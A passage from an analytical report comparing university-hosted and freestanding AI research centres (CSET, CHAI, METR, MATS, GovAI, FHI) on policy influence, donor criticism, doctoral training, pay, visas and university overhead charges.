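Georgetown's location helps with these meetings, but a freestanding center could get the same benefit by renting an office in Washington, and a university in California could not offer it. CSET has also built its own connections. In October 2025 it set up an advisory board whose six founding members include Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls as a senior Commerce Department official. A freestanding center could have invited him too. Georgetown's name may have mattered most in 2019, before CSET had any reports to show, because officials might have had no reason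 to respond to a new freestanding center.

### From findings to hearings and rules

CSET's best-known policy work began with computer chips. According to CSET, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, explains why advanced AI depends on specialized chips. Later research mapped the companies and countries that supply chips and the machines for making them. It identified ways to secure American supplies and limit China's, since China would need foreign machines to expand its own production.

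In 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave billions of dollars to chip production in the United States. That October, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In its account of its first five years, CSET said that its work had helped lay the groundwork for the act and informed several administrations' thinking about chipmaking equipment.

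The timing fits, and Khan later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, so CSET's ideas had an obvious route into government. But Congress would probably have passed something similar without CSET, because the pandemic had caused a chip shortage that stopped car factories, and chip companies were lobbying for subsidies. The claim about equipment is more plausible, because fewer people had studied the subject and the details mattered more, but the main evidence for it is CSET's own account.

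In a second case, the order of events is clearer, but CSET's influence is again uncertain. In a February 2023 report, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and called for more detailed data on such investments. In August, President Biden ordered restrictions on some investments in Chinese technology and required investors to notify the Treasury of others. The notifications would provide some of the data Weinstein and Luong had called for. CSET said only that the order "reflected some of the same policies" it had recommended. Officials were already debating such restrictions when the report came out, so they may have reached the same idea independently.

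Citations are better evidence because anyone can look them up. In May 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, published its first annual report. According to CSET, the committee cited the center's research heavily and highlighted its recommendations on immigration. The White House also referred to work by CSET's Ali Crawford on prize competitions when it updated its plan for AI research that year. Furnas and colleagues point out that officials may cite research to support what they had already decided, so a citation proves that someone in government knew of the work but not that it changed a decision.

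Sam Bresnick's *Which Ties Will Bind?* examined how American technology companies' business in China might affect their decisions during a war. In November 2024, he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about the two countries' dependence on each other's technology. According to CSET, the report "featured extensively" at the hearing and was quoted at length. The senators gave his argument a public audience, but CSET does not credit the report with any rule or law.

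METR's ideas reached governments by a different route. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards and agrees not to go further until it has them. Anthropic published the first one that month and credited ARC Evals with helping to develop it.

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for severe risks. California made part of this practice law in 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. This requirement closely resembles METR's proposal, but Anthropic and other companies had adopted versions of the proposal by then, so legislators may have been copying the companies rather than METR.

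METR, a freestanding center, gained policymakers' attention through its specialist knowledge, without a university's name or a founding team full of former officials. It had experience testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, which few organizations outside the AI companies had. Part of that attention came through companies that governments were already listening to. CSET, based in Washington, reached policymakers more directly, through Congress and federal agencies.

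Freestanding think tanks in Washington can use the same official channels as CSET. In CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a group of researchers supported the Commerce Department's updated rule on chip exports and called for an explicit strategy behind it, drawing on their earlier research. Anyone may send the department such a comment, so the document shows that the researchers took part in the process but not what effect they had.

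### Did Georgetown protect CSET from criticism of its donor?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships. Critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from harms AI was already causing to speculative catastrophes. They also argued that strict rules for advanced models could protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organization, and Horizon denied that its program promoted a particular policy.

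In December, Politico reported that RAND, a large freestanding research nonprofit, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND, whose chief executive since 2022 was Jason Matheny, defended its independence.

CSET had the same founder and had received several times as much from the same donor, but neither report was mainly about it. It was in the news that autumn mainly for a paper that had criticized OpenAI. Its university host may have helped, since a reader who sees "Georgetown University" on a report is less likely to think of a Silicon Valley fortune than one who sees an unfamiliar nonprofit's name.

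There are other explanations. The fellows worked in the offices that were writing AI legislation, and RAND had been involved in a specific executive order, so reporters had a more direct story to tell about influence than they did with CSET's published research. RAND was criticized even though it is older and better known in defense policy than almost any university center. Matheny attracted much less criticism over the same donor when he was at Georgetown, but that was before ChatGPT made AI policy a national issue.

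The accusation also fits CSET's founding grant poorly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy listed as one risk of funding CSET that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful. Its views may have changed by 2023, but it did not found CSET to campaign for regulation. But it chose a leader who it believed shared its interest in doing as much good as possible, and a donor can influence advice through such choices without asking for a particular conclusion.

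CSET's *Funding Policy* commits it to independent analysis and rules out lobbying. Staff must declare outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET regularly reviews the declarations and can take people off a project. A freestanding center could adopt all of these rules, but its board could also rewrite them. CSET must also follow Georgetown's policy on financial conflicts of interest, even if its director disagrees with it. Because that policy deals with financial conflicts, it would do little to address the critics' worry that a donor had picked people who already agreed with the donor.

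## How does the host affect who can be recruited and trained?

Doctoral students do much of the research at a university center. CHAI (2022) had roughly 25 of them, more than its faculty investigators and postdocs combined. A freestanding center can employ doctoral students but depends on universities to admit them.

### How a doctoral student reaches a center

CHAI does not admit its own students. At Berkeley, as at most American universities, people apply to a department or graduate program, whose professors decide whom to admit. In CHAI's *Our People*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson tells prospective students to apply to Berkeley and mention her name. Individual professors can influence the decision, since a department has little reason to admit someone nobody wants to supervise.

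Each student also needs an adviser, who helps the student choose a topic and judges when the work is good enough for a degree. When CHAI (2022) announced four new doctoral students that August, Stuart Russell was advising Erik Jenner and Pieter Abbeel was advising Jakub Grudzien.

The adviser's grants usually cover the student's tuition and a stipend for living costs, and the student does research in return. Donations to CHAI can help pay for this. Some students cost a center much less because they have their own fellowships. Cassidy Laidlaw, for example, won a US defense fellowship, and Karim Abdel Sadek has a fellowship for research on cooperative AI.

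A university center can also attract students who came to the university to study something else. Rohin Shah began a doctorate on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that AI safety was important. Vael Gates earned a doctorate in neuroscience under Tom Griffiths, a psychologist on CHAI's faculty. A freestanding center would have had to persuade them to leave their doctorates or work for it on the side.

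This supply of students depends on faculty lines, the professorships that a university funds and assigns to its departments. CHAI gains a supervisor whenever a Berkeley professor joins, usually without paying that person's salary. But departments hire for their own needs, and Pierson and Serina Chang, two of the Berkeley professors on CHAI's faculty, work largely on health and social questions.

CSET gets less from this system because most of its researchers are analysts, who normally cannot admit doctoral students or be their main supervisors. Someone who wanted to write a dissertation at CSET would need a Georgetown professor to supervise it and a department that accepted the topic. A political science department might not count a study of Chinese chip suppliers as a contribution to the field, even if the study was very useful to the Commerce Department.

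CSET can still hire students as interns, and has hired many, but interns rarely stay long enough for a multi-year project. Georgetown could give CSET its own faculty positions, but CSET would then probably have to share hiring decisions with academic departments, which would look for publications in journals in their own fields rather than experience in government.

### Where CHAI's students went

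CHAI lists 15 former doctoral students among its alumni. Three are professors: Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernandez Fisac at Princeton. Seven work at companies, including two at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI. The other five went to freestanding nonprofits. Adam Gleave founded FAR.ai, where Gates also works. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Lawrence Chan works at METR, and Daniel Filan is a research manager at MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers.

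The list is incomplete and partly out of date. It omits Scott Emmons, who earned a Berkeley doctorate under Russell and now works at Google DeepMind; CHAI lists him as an affiliate instead. It still places one graduate at Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors stopped funding in 2024, and describes Chan's doctorate as still in progress.

A count of where people work also depends on when it is made, because people change jobs. CHAI (2021) reported that Gates was going to Stanford as a postdoc and Thomas Krendl Gilbert to Cornell Tech. Gilbert now runs a company, Hortus AI. A count made in 2021 would have put two more people in universities.

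Even so, a third of the former students on the list went to freestanding nonprofits, so CHAI has trained researchers for the centers it is compared with. FAR.ai's founder spent six years at Berkeley. METR's connection to CHAI is weaker, because its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was an intern in CHAI's first cohort in 2017 but did not do a doctorate there, and Chan worked at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, before joining METR.

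A freestanding center may look cheaper than it would if it had to train all of its own researchers. CHAI's spending includes training people who later work elsewhere, while METR can hire someone after Berkeley and its donors have paid for several years of training.

CHAI probably deserves only part of the credit for these careers. Students who choose Russell as an adviser are often interested in AI safety already, and Filan was working on the risks of self-modifying AI in 2016. Some of them would have entered the field without CHAI. Shah's case is stronger evidence of CHAI's influence, because CHAI let a student with another specialty change subjects without starting again.

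The three professors may matter disproportionately because they can supervise doctorates themselves. Sadigh supervised Erdem Biyik at Stanford. Biyik then became a postdoc at Berkeley under Russell and Anca Dragan, and is now a professor at the University of Southern California. Hadfield-Menell advised Julian Yocum at MIT before Yocum started a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. A researcher at a freestanding nonprofit could have mentored both, but the nonprofit could not have awarded either a degree.

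CHAI also recruits through internships, much as freestanding centers do. At least four of the doctoral students on its list, including Yocum and Jenner, were interns there first. An internship lets a professor see how someone works before taking them on as a student for five years or more.

### GPI's predoctoral program

GPI used its place at Oxford to prepare people for doctorates in economics. According to GPI's announcement of its predoctoral program, fellows would spend one or two years assisting GPI's senior researchers and professors in Oxford's economics department. They would have desks in the department and could attend its seminars and apply to take a course from its master's program.

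Economics departments give a lot of weight to letters of recommendation from economists they know. A fellow who had worked for an Oxford professor could get such a letter. A freestanding institute could have paid the same assistants, but would have needed an agreement with a university to give them similar access.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reports 14 placements of former predoctoral fellows. Two went to Chicago, two to the London School of Economics, and one each to Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan business school, Oxford, the Toulouse School of Economics and Zurich. These are very good results for a small program, but GPI does not give the total number of fellows, so a success rate can't be calculated. Applicants strong enough to be selected might also have done well from another predoctoral post.

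The program needed the cooperation of both Oxford's economics department, where the fellows had desks, and its Faculty of Philosophy, which advertised the jobs. The same faculty froze hiring at FHI in 2020.

### Training without degrees

Freestanding centers find new researchers through internships, residencies (temporary research jobs) and fellowships, such as GovAI's three-month program. They can also share a student with a university. For example, Chan worked at METR while the Berkeley professors Dragan and Russell supervised his doctorate.

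MATS, an independent nonprofit, recruits for many employers. It matches fellows with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, mostly in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the program is not part of UC Berkeley, although it sometimes supports mentors there, and fellows do not get student cards.

A MATS fellow does full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS also employs research managers, who track each project and help when it gets stuck. Afterward, fellows can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, work in the center's own offices, so its staff can see how they do research before deciding whether to hire them.

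According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's program was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added an autumn program and moved to three cohorts a year, while most doctoral programs admit students once a year.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer round, reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. A language model scored the applications before mentors ranked the remaining candidates. For experimental research, the score was 50% research skills, 35% technical ability and 15% soft skills. Mathematics counted for only 7% of the total, and programming and machine learning engineering made up the rest of the technical portion. A doctoral program in computer science would probably give more weight to courses, grades and professors' letters.

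MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier announcement, MATS put the share at about 80% and said that around 10% had co-founded an AI safety organization or research team. Neither figure shows how much difference the program made, because MATS selects people who want these careers and have already done well in tests and interviews.

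In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their resumes, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS cautions that successful alumni were more likely to respond. Still, the answers suggest that a few months with a respected mentor can, like a degree, give employers a reason to take an applicant seriously.

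Some people also go from MATS to universities. MATS reports that in a 2024 group that had received extra funding, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 6% were working at technical safety organizations, 33% were doing independent research, and 17% had not found work. A fellowship can therefore lead to a doctorate, and a freestanding program can help a university find students.

### How do the training routes compare?

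The table compares the three routes. The length of the doctorate is the average for the 13 former CHAI students whose start and end years CHAI lists. The doctorate's cost is based on the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which in recent years has paid $37,000 a year to students and $16,000 a year to universities toward tuition and fees. Berkeley's actual costs may be higher.

| | Doctorate at CHAI | GPI predoctoral post | MATS fellowship |
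|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 5½ years | 1–2 years | 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months |
| Pay | $37,000 a year, on a national fellowship | £29,614–£35,326 a year, for jobs advertised in 2021–22 | $6,400 a month in winter 2027, plus housing and meals |
| Who selects | A department's professors | The university | MATS and its mentors |
| Qualification | Doctorate | None | None |

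At the national fellowship's rates, a doctorate of five and a half years costs about $290,000. A place on MATS's summer 2027 program comes with a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, or $43,200 in total. One doctorate costs as much as six or seven MATS places. These figures exclude MATS's housing, meals, travel and staff, and the university's overhead.

But a MATS fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate. Its stipend works out at $76,800 a year, compared with the $53,000 that the national fellowship pays the student and university together. A donor who wants to find out whether many people are suited to AI safety will get more from MATS, but a doctoral student is probably a cheaper way to get years of work on one difficult problem.

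MATS also divides a similar amount of research time among far more people than CHAI does. In summer 2026, 120 MATS fellows worked for 12 weeks each, which adds up to about 28 years of research. The four students who joined CHAI in 2022 will do about 22 years in total if they take the usual time to finish. With only 12 weeks, most MATS fellows will have had little chance to recover from a bad first idea.

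### Pay, engineers and computing

Universities usually attach each job to a pay grade. The University of Oxford's *Pre-Doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* lists GPI's post at Grade 6, a range then worth about $40,000 to $48,000. GPI could not simply offer twice as much, even if a donor was willing to pay. A freestanding center's board can set its own scale. MATS's announcement of its winter program lists a monthly stipend of $5,000 for autumn 2026 and $6,400 for the following winter.

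GovAI, a freestanding center, spent nearly $180,000 on staff in 2025 for each person it employed at the end of the year, according to its accounts. This figure includes taxes and benefits and covers managers and lawyers as well as researchers, so it is only a rough guide to spending on experienced staff and cannot be compared directly with pay for a junior post at Oxford. But a center spending at that level can compete for people whom a university's research pay grades would not attract.

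Pay matters most for engineers, because AI companies want to hire the same people. A university-hosted center can still employ research engineers, as CHAI has. Cody Wild and Steven Wang held this job there from 2018 to 2021. Wild then went to Google Research and Wang began a master's degree, according to CHAI (2021). Ian Baker, who had built machine learning systems at Dropbox, later took a similar job at CHAI. The nonprofit BERI has paid for some of the center's engineers and interns.

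Universities have a clearer career path for professors than for engineers. A postdoc can hope for a faculty job, as Karthika Mohan did before moving from CHAI to Oregon State University. An engineer without a doctorate can't hope for a similar promotion. Chan's title at METR is "member of technical staff", which AI companies often give to both researchers and engineers.

A tenured professor has much more job security than anyone at a freestanding center. But few people at a university center have tenure. Postdocs, engineers and analysts usually depend on grants or fixed-term contracts. FHI's researchers lost their jobs even though Oxford was in no financial danger. Doctoral students are somewhat safer, since a university can usually find them another adviser if their center closes.

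The host seems to matter less for computing, which either kind of center can buy with a grant. If an hour on a specialized AI chip costs $3, a MATS fellow's $24,000 computing budget pays for 8,000 hours, enough to run four chips continuously for about 12 weeks. That is enough for many experiments on existing models but far too little to train a leading one. MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for technical projects in winter 2027, so some fellows may have twice as much.

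### Hiring researchers from abroad

Universities have an advantage in bringing young researchers to the United States because they can sponsor student visas, which have no annual cap. Three of the four doctoral students CHAI announced in 2022 had studied in Europe. MATS uses the J-1 exchange visitor visa and can often place fellows in London if they have trouble getting one.

For longer jobs, many employers use the H-1B, a visa for skilled work that normally requires a degree. The annual cap is 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Demand usually exceeds the cap, so the government holds a lottery each spring for jobs that can start in October.

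US law exempts universities, their affiliated nonprofits, and nonprofit and government research organizations from the H-1B visa cap. Exempt employers can apply at any time of year without entering the lottery. CHAI and CSET get this exemption through their universities. A freestanding center has to show that it is tax-exempt and that research is a fundamental part of its work, which should be easier for METR or Epoch AI than for a group that mainly campaigns. If a center still has a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor normally has to qualify instead.

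Employers exempt from the cap still had to pay the $100,000 fee that President Trump ordered in September 2025 for each new H-1B petition. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) applied the fee to the lottery "and any other H-1B petitions", which included those from universities and research nonprofits. The University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Presidential Proclamation* (2025) states that the fee was for workers outside the United States and did not apply to extensions for existing employees.

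The fee therefore gave centers a reason to hire foreigners who were already in the country. A nonprofit could generally hire a foreign graduate of Berkeley without paying it, but would owe $100,000 to bring someone with the same skills from Oxford. That is almost the cost of two years of doctoral study at the national fellowship's rates. Universities would also owe the fee for a postdoc recruited from abroad on an H-1B, but not for admitting a doctoral student.

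In June 2026 a federal judge struck down the $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, ruling in a case brought by 20 states that the administration had exceeded its authority (Daily Herald, *What to know about Trump’s $100,000 fee on H-1B visas*, 2026). On July 24 an appeals court refused to let the government collect the fee during the appeal (Immi-USA, *H-1B $100,000 Fee will Only Apply to New Petitions Starting 9/21/25*). Trump's order imposing the fee was due to expire in September, but he extended it (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026). Employers do not have to pay while the court's block remains in place, but a center planning to hire from abroad in 2027 has to allow for the possibility that the government will win its appeal. Centers with offices in London, such as GovAI, can avoid the fee by employing people there.

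## What does a university charge, and what does the charge buy?

The estimate of what a doctorate costs included a stipend and tuition but not the student's desk, the building or the staff who manage the grant. The omitted items are indirect costs, or overhead, which support many projects at once. The Hewlett Foundation's *Hewlett Indirect Cost Policy* (2019) gives rent, information systems, accounting, personnel staff and lawyers as examples. Direct costs, such as a researcher's salary on a particular study, belong to one project. A university covers most of a center's overhead and takes a percentage of its grants in return, while a freestanding center has to pay for its own.

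### How the US government's rate works

American universities negotiate their overhead rates with the federal government. A campus adds up what it spent in one year on the buildings, libraries and administration that supported research, and divides the total by the direct cost of that research. Federal officials review the result and negotiate it down. The final rate applies to new grants for the next three to five years, according to the University of California.

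Berkeley's indirect cost rate for on-campus research is 60.5%, so $100 of eligible direct costs brings the university another $60.50, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). *Contracts & Grants*, from the Lawrence Hall of Science, Berkeley's public science center, lists the same rate for research and 40% for other sponsored work. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* lists a similar provisional rate of 62% for fiscal 2027.

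Universities receive less than these rates suggest because the government doesn't apply them to expensive equipment, tuition, fellowships, rent and most of the money that a university passes to other institutions. IFP's *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a brief from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a university with a 60% rate and a project with $1 million in direct costs. If $275,000 of that goes to excluded equipment and outside research, the university can charge 60% of the other $725,000, which is $435,000, for an effective rate of 43.5%.

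Real grants show a similar gap. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) covers more than 350 institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The institutions' negotiated indirect cost rates averaged 58%, but NIH paid them an average of 42%.

The exclusions reduce overhead for a center with many students. Suppose a federal grant pays a Berkeley doctoral student $37,000 in salary and $16,000 in tuition. The university can charge $22,385 in overhead on the salary and nothing on the tuition, so its effective rate is 42%. If the student has a fellowship instead of a salary, the university can't charge any overhead.

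### Why foundations pay less

The federal government began paying overhead during the Second World War, when it needed universities for military research and promised them "no profit, no loss". Foundations never made that promise, and most would rather pay for research than for buildings. Carnegie Mellon's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023) lists the overhead rates that dozens of American foundations pay universities. Most pay between nothing and 20%, though the MacArthur Foundation pays up to 29%. *The distribution of indirect cost recovery in academic research* (Graddy-Reed, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) also found that nonfederal funders cover less of universities' overhead than the government does.

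Universities accept these terms partly because they might otherwise lose the grant. Their own rules also make it easier to accept a low rate from a funder that publishes its limit and applies it to everyone. The University of California keeps a list of such funders, and its campuses can accept their rates without a separate exception for each grant. For other funders, a campus official, not the professor leading the project, has to approve the lower rate.

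Stanford has a similar list, but its *Research Policy Handbook* lets it charge a funder more if it learns that the funder pays a higher rate elsewhere. A foundation that makes an exception for one university could therefore end up paying more at Stanford, so it has good reason to refuse all exceptions.

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits a university's overhead to 10% of total direct costs. A $110 grant can therefore include at most $10 of overhead, because the percentage applies to the $100 of direct costs, not the whole grant. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the funder calls the university limit "non-negotiable" and says it typically limits other organizations to 15%.

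Other large foundations have been stricter with universities than with other nonprofits. The Gates Foundation's *Historical indirect cost policy* (2010) allowed American universities 10% and most other nonprofits 15%. The Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work* describes a presumed rate of 10% for universities and no fixed limit for American nonprofits. Foundations may think a university can cover the rest of its indirect costs from other income, which a small nonprofit usually can't do.

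Coefficient Giving also forbids a university to charge overhead on money it passes to subgrantees. This rule could affect CHAI, whose original investigators included professors at Cornell and Michigan. If Berkeley received a $10 million grant and passed $2 million to those universities, it could charge at most $727,000 in overhead, compared with $909,000 if it spent the whole grant itself.

The odd size of CHAI's founding grant suggests that its budget included a similar charge. The $5,555,550 divides into five annual payments of $1,111,110, and taking 10% off each payment leaves almost exactly $1 million. If Open Philanthropy arrived at the figure this way, overhead was about 11% of direct costs, slightly more than the present rule allows.

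### Berkeley's fees on gifts

UC Berkeley charges differently when a donor supports a center with a gift. Under its *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006), it takes 5% of an ordinary gift to pay for fundraising and related work. The chancellor and the part of the university that benefits from the gift each get half of this fee.

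Berkeley charges a one-time fee of 10.5% on research gifts. A research gift supports particular faculty members or a research program, and the donor cannot take it back or require deliverables. Of the gift, 7.5% goes to the unit that administers it, 2% to central research offices and 1% to funds for future research.

Berkeley last revised this policy in July 2021 and planned to review it by June 2025. The UC Berkeley Foundation, which raises money for the university, still listed the policy on its website in 2026, so the fees probably still apply.

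Berkeley's research fee is 10.5% of the whole gift, while Coefficient Giving limits overhead to 10% of direct costs. A $100 research gift leaves $89.50 after the fee, so the fee is about 11.7% of what remains. If all of the fee counts as overhead, it exceeds the limit. Berkeley could argue that some of it doesn't count, because the administering unit is supposed to spend its share on managing that particular gift.

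If a donor refuses to pay Berkeley's 5% fee, a dean who badly wants the gift can give up the school's half and pay the chancellor's half from other funds. The policy has no such exception for the 10.5% fee. The simplest way to avoid a conflict over fees is to treat the money as a sponsored grant, since the university can then accept the funder's published rate. A sponsored grant usually means more paperwork and less freedom, so a center might prefer to pay the slightly higher fee on a gift if its donor allowed it.

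A sponsored grant with a 10% indirect cost rate does not get the federal exclusions, which exempt some direct costs from the charge. UC Santa Cruz's *Policies and Procedures Impacting Sponsored Projects* tells staff to apply a foundation's reduced rate to all direct costs, including tuition and fellowships.

Elsewhere, professors may have to help cover the shortfall. According to Harvard's *Indirect Costs*, a professor can charge rent and administrators' salaries directly to the grant, if the funder allows it, until these charges equal the overhead the university gives up. The professor can also use discretionary money or, in rare cases, ask for a subsidy. Charging rent directly keeps the official overhead rate low, but the donor still pays the rent. Stanford keeps a separate infrastructure charge even when it waives all overhead, according to its *Indirect (F&A) Cost Waivers*. A donor comparing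 universities should therefore ask for the whole budget as well as the rate.

### What is left of $10 million

The table shows how much of a $10 million grant or gift a center could spend on direct costs under each set of terms. When the charge is a percentage of direct costs, the amount left is the grant divided by one plus the rate. A 10% charge leaves $10 million ÷ 1.10, or $9.09 million.

| Terms | Overhead | Left for direct costs |
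|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's limit for universities: 10% of direct costs | $0.91 million | $9.09 million |
| Berkeley's research gift fee: 10.5% of the gift | $1.05 million | $8.95 million |
| Coefficient Giving's usual limit for other organizations: 15% of direct costs | $1.30 million | $8.70 million |
| Berkeley's federal rate, with 27.5% of direct costs excluded | $3.05 million | $6.95 million |
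| Berkeley's federal rate on all direct costs | $3.77 million | $6.23 million |

The last row overstates what Berkeley would take from most federal grants, because it leaves out the exclusions. The row above it excludes the same share of costs as IFP's example and is more realistic. Even by that estimate, a center keeps about $2.1 million more under Coefficient Giving's limit than it would at the federal rate.

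### Who pays the difference?

The University of California uses its federal overhead rate as a proxy for the full cost of supporting research, and warns that every exception leaves less money for administration and buildings. On a federal grant with $9.09 million in direct costs and the same exclusions, Berkeley would charge about $3.99 million in overhead. Under Coefficient Giving's limit, it gets $0.91 million. By the university's reasoning, Berkeley is subsidizing the center by about $3.1 million.

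The federal rate covers constructing, maintaining and running buildings, as well as libraries, student services, and administration in departments and central offices. The central offices include the grants staff and the committees that review conflicts of interest and research on people. For example, a CHAI researcher who wants volunteers to teach a robot may need approval from one of these committees. General administration normally also includes the university's lawyers and insurance.

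The true subsidy is probably much smaller than $3.1 million. The rate is an average for the whole campus, including chemistry and biology laboratories that cost far more to run than offices for programmers. It also covers libraries and a legal office that Berkeley would keep if CHAI closed. But CHAI's offices do count toward the subsidy, because another group could use them.

MIT charges most federal funders 62% for research on campus but only 5.9% for research elsewhere. The University of California also gives an off-campus rate to projects that work in rented space and charge the rent to their grants. A center that rented its own offices would therefore have a good case for a rate well below the main federal one, though it would need money for the rent.

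Foundations can pay 10% partly because the government pays more. In 2025, NIH and three other federal agencies said they would cap overhead at 15%. Courts blocked the caps, and Congress kept the negotiated rates in its funding laws for fiscal 2026. In June 2026 the White House proposed a rule that would leave the rates alone but direct agencies to prefer institutions with lower ones, other things being equal (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*).

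The University of California accepts 10% for overhead from foundations but has fought the government's 15% limit. In a letter to the House of Representatives, the university's president and campus chancellors (Milliken, Lyons and colleagues) asked for support for a different way of paying overhead. These positions are consistent because a university can afford to give foundations a discount only while someone else pays for most of its buildings and offices. If federal payments fell sharply, Berkeley would have a stronger reason to refuse grants like CHAI's or to charge more of their overhead as direct costs.

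### Are freestanding centers cheaper?

GovAI expected lower administrative overhead when it left Oxford, but federal figures give little reason to expect this in general. IFP reports that hospitals and independent research institutes tend to have higher overhead rates than universities. One possible reason is that since 1991 the government has capped universities' administrative charges at 26% of eligible direct costs, but has not capped other institutions' charges in the same way.

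Not every independent institute charges more than Berkeley. The Northern California Institute for Research and Education, a medical research nonprofit in San Francisco, has a provisional overhead rate of 52.8% until September 2026, according to its *Nonprofit Rate Agreement* (2025). But medical research needs laboratories and equipment that an AI center does not, so these rates are a poor guide to what METR or Epoch AI spends on overhead.

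GovAI's own spending gives a better, though very rough, estimate of its overhead. If its two hiring specialists, office manager and general counsel each cost the center's average of nearly $180,000 per employee, together they would cost about $720,000 a year, or 6.4% of everything else GovAI spent in 2025. The lawyer probably costs more than the average and the office manager less. The estimate also leaves out rent, insurance, accounting, computer systems and the director's time, so GovAI's full overhead is very likely above the 10% that Coefficient Giving pays a university.

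These costs are harder for small centers to bear. Paying a lawyer $180,000 would use 1.5% of GovAI's budget but 9% of a $2 million budget. A new center can avoid hiring one by using outside lawyers or joining a fiscal sponsor, which usually takes a percentage of a project's income. Coefficient Giving suggests fiscal sponsorship to groups that are just starting.

American nonprofits' tax filings don't show how their overhead compares with a university's, because nonprofits and universities classify costs differently. A nonprofit divides its spending among programs, management and fundraising. It can count rent for its researchers' offices as a program expense, while Berkeley would normally count the same space as overhead. A nonprofit that reports spending 12% on management may therefore have much higher overhead than a university that charges 12%.

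An overhead limit also means less when a donor supports a whole organization rather than one project. Giving What We Can, a charity that passes donations to other organizations, applies the 10% limit in its *Policy on indirect costs* only to grants for particular projects. MIRI could spend Open Philanthropy's general support on rent and accountants as well as mathematicians, and could decide how much went to each.

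A university is therefore probably the cheaper host for a donor who pays only 10%, at least for overhead. A freestanding center could much more easily keep its overhead below Berkeley's full federal rate. It could also cost society less if it needs less space and administration than a university provides, even though its donors would pay more.

These figures exclude the time a center's own staff spend dealing with the university. FHI's staff reported needing 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account at Oxford, which at five minutes each is about 26 hours of work. If everyone at a center lost two hours of a 40-hour week this way, the center would lose 5% of the work it pays for. If nearly all of its direct costs are salaries, that loss is about half the size of a 10% overhead charge. Staff at freestanding centers also lose time to negotiating leases, preparing for audits and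 reporting to the board. But their director can simplify a procedure or hire someone to handle it, while the director of a university center often needs permission from people outside it.

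## How did faculty governance affect the speed and survival of Oxford's institutes?

FHI needed that kind of permission from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its hiring and money. The institute began in 2005 as a three-year project with a handful of researchers. It grew to about 40 staff and lasted almost 19 years, but closed with much of its largest grant unspent.

Most of the public evidence about what went wrong comes from FHI's own people. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's account, written after 18 years at the institute, that Sandberg warned was neither complete nor unbiased. The journalist Tom Ough later interviewed many former staff. His book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), is hosted on the website of Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder and director. A shorter version, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, appeared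 in a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's most important funder. Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a short statement it had already released, and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment.

### What Oxford gave FHI

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty when a colleague told him that James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research about the future at Oxford. Bostrom took his idea to the university's fundraising office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI. Bostrom probably would never have had a chance at this money without an Oxford job.

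The money reached FHI through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across the university's departments. According to Sandberg, the school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. It supplied about 60% of the institute's funding until 2016 and helped its researchers take their work to policymakers. In its first years, FHI also shared offices with an established Oxford center for practical ethics.

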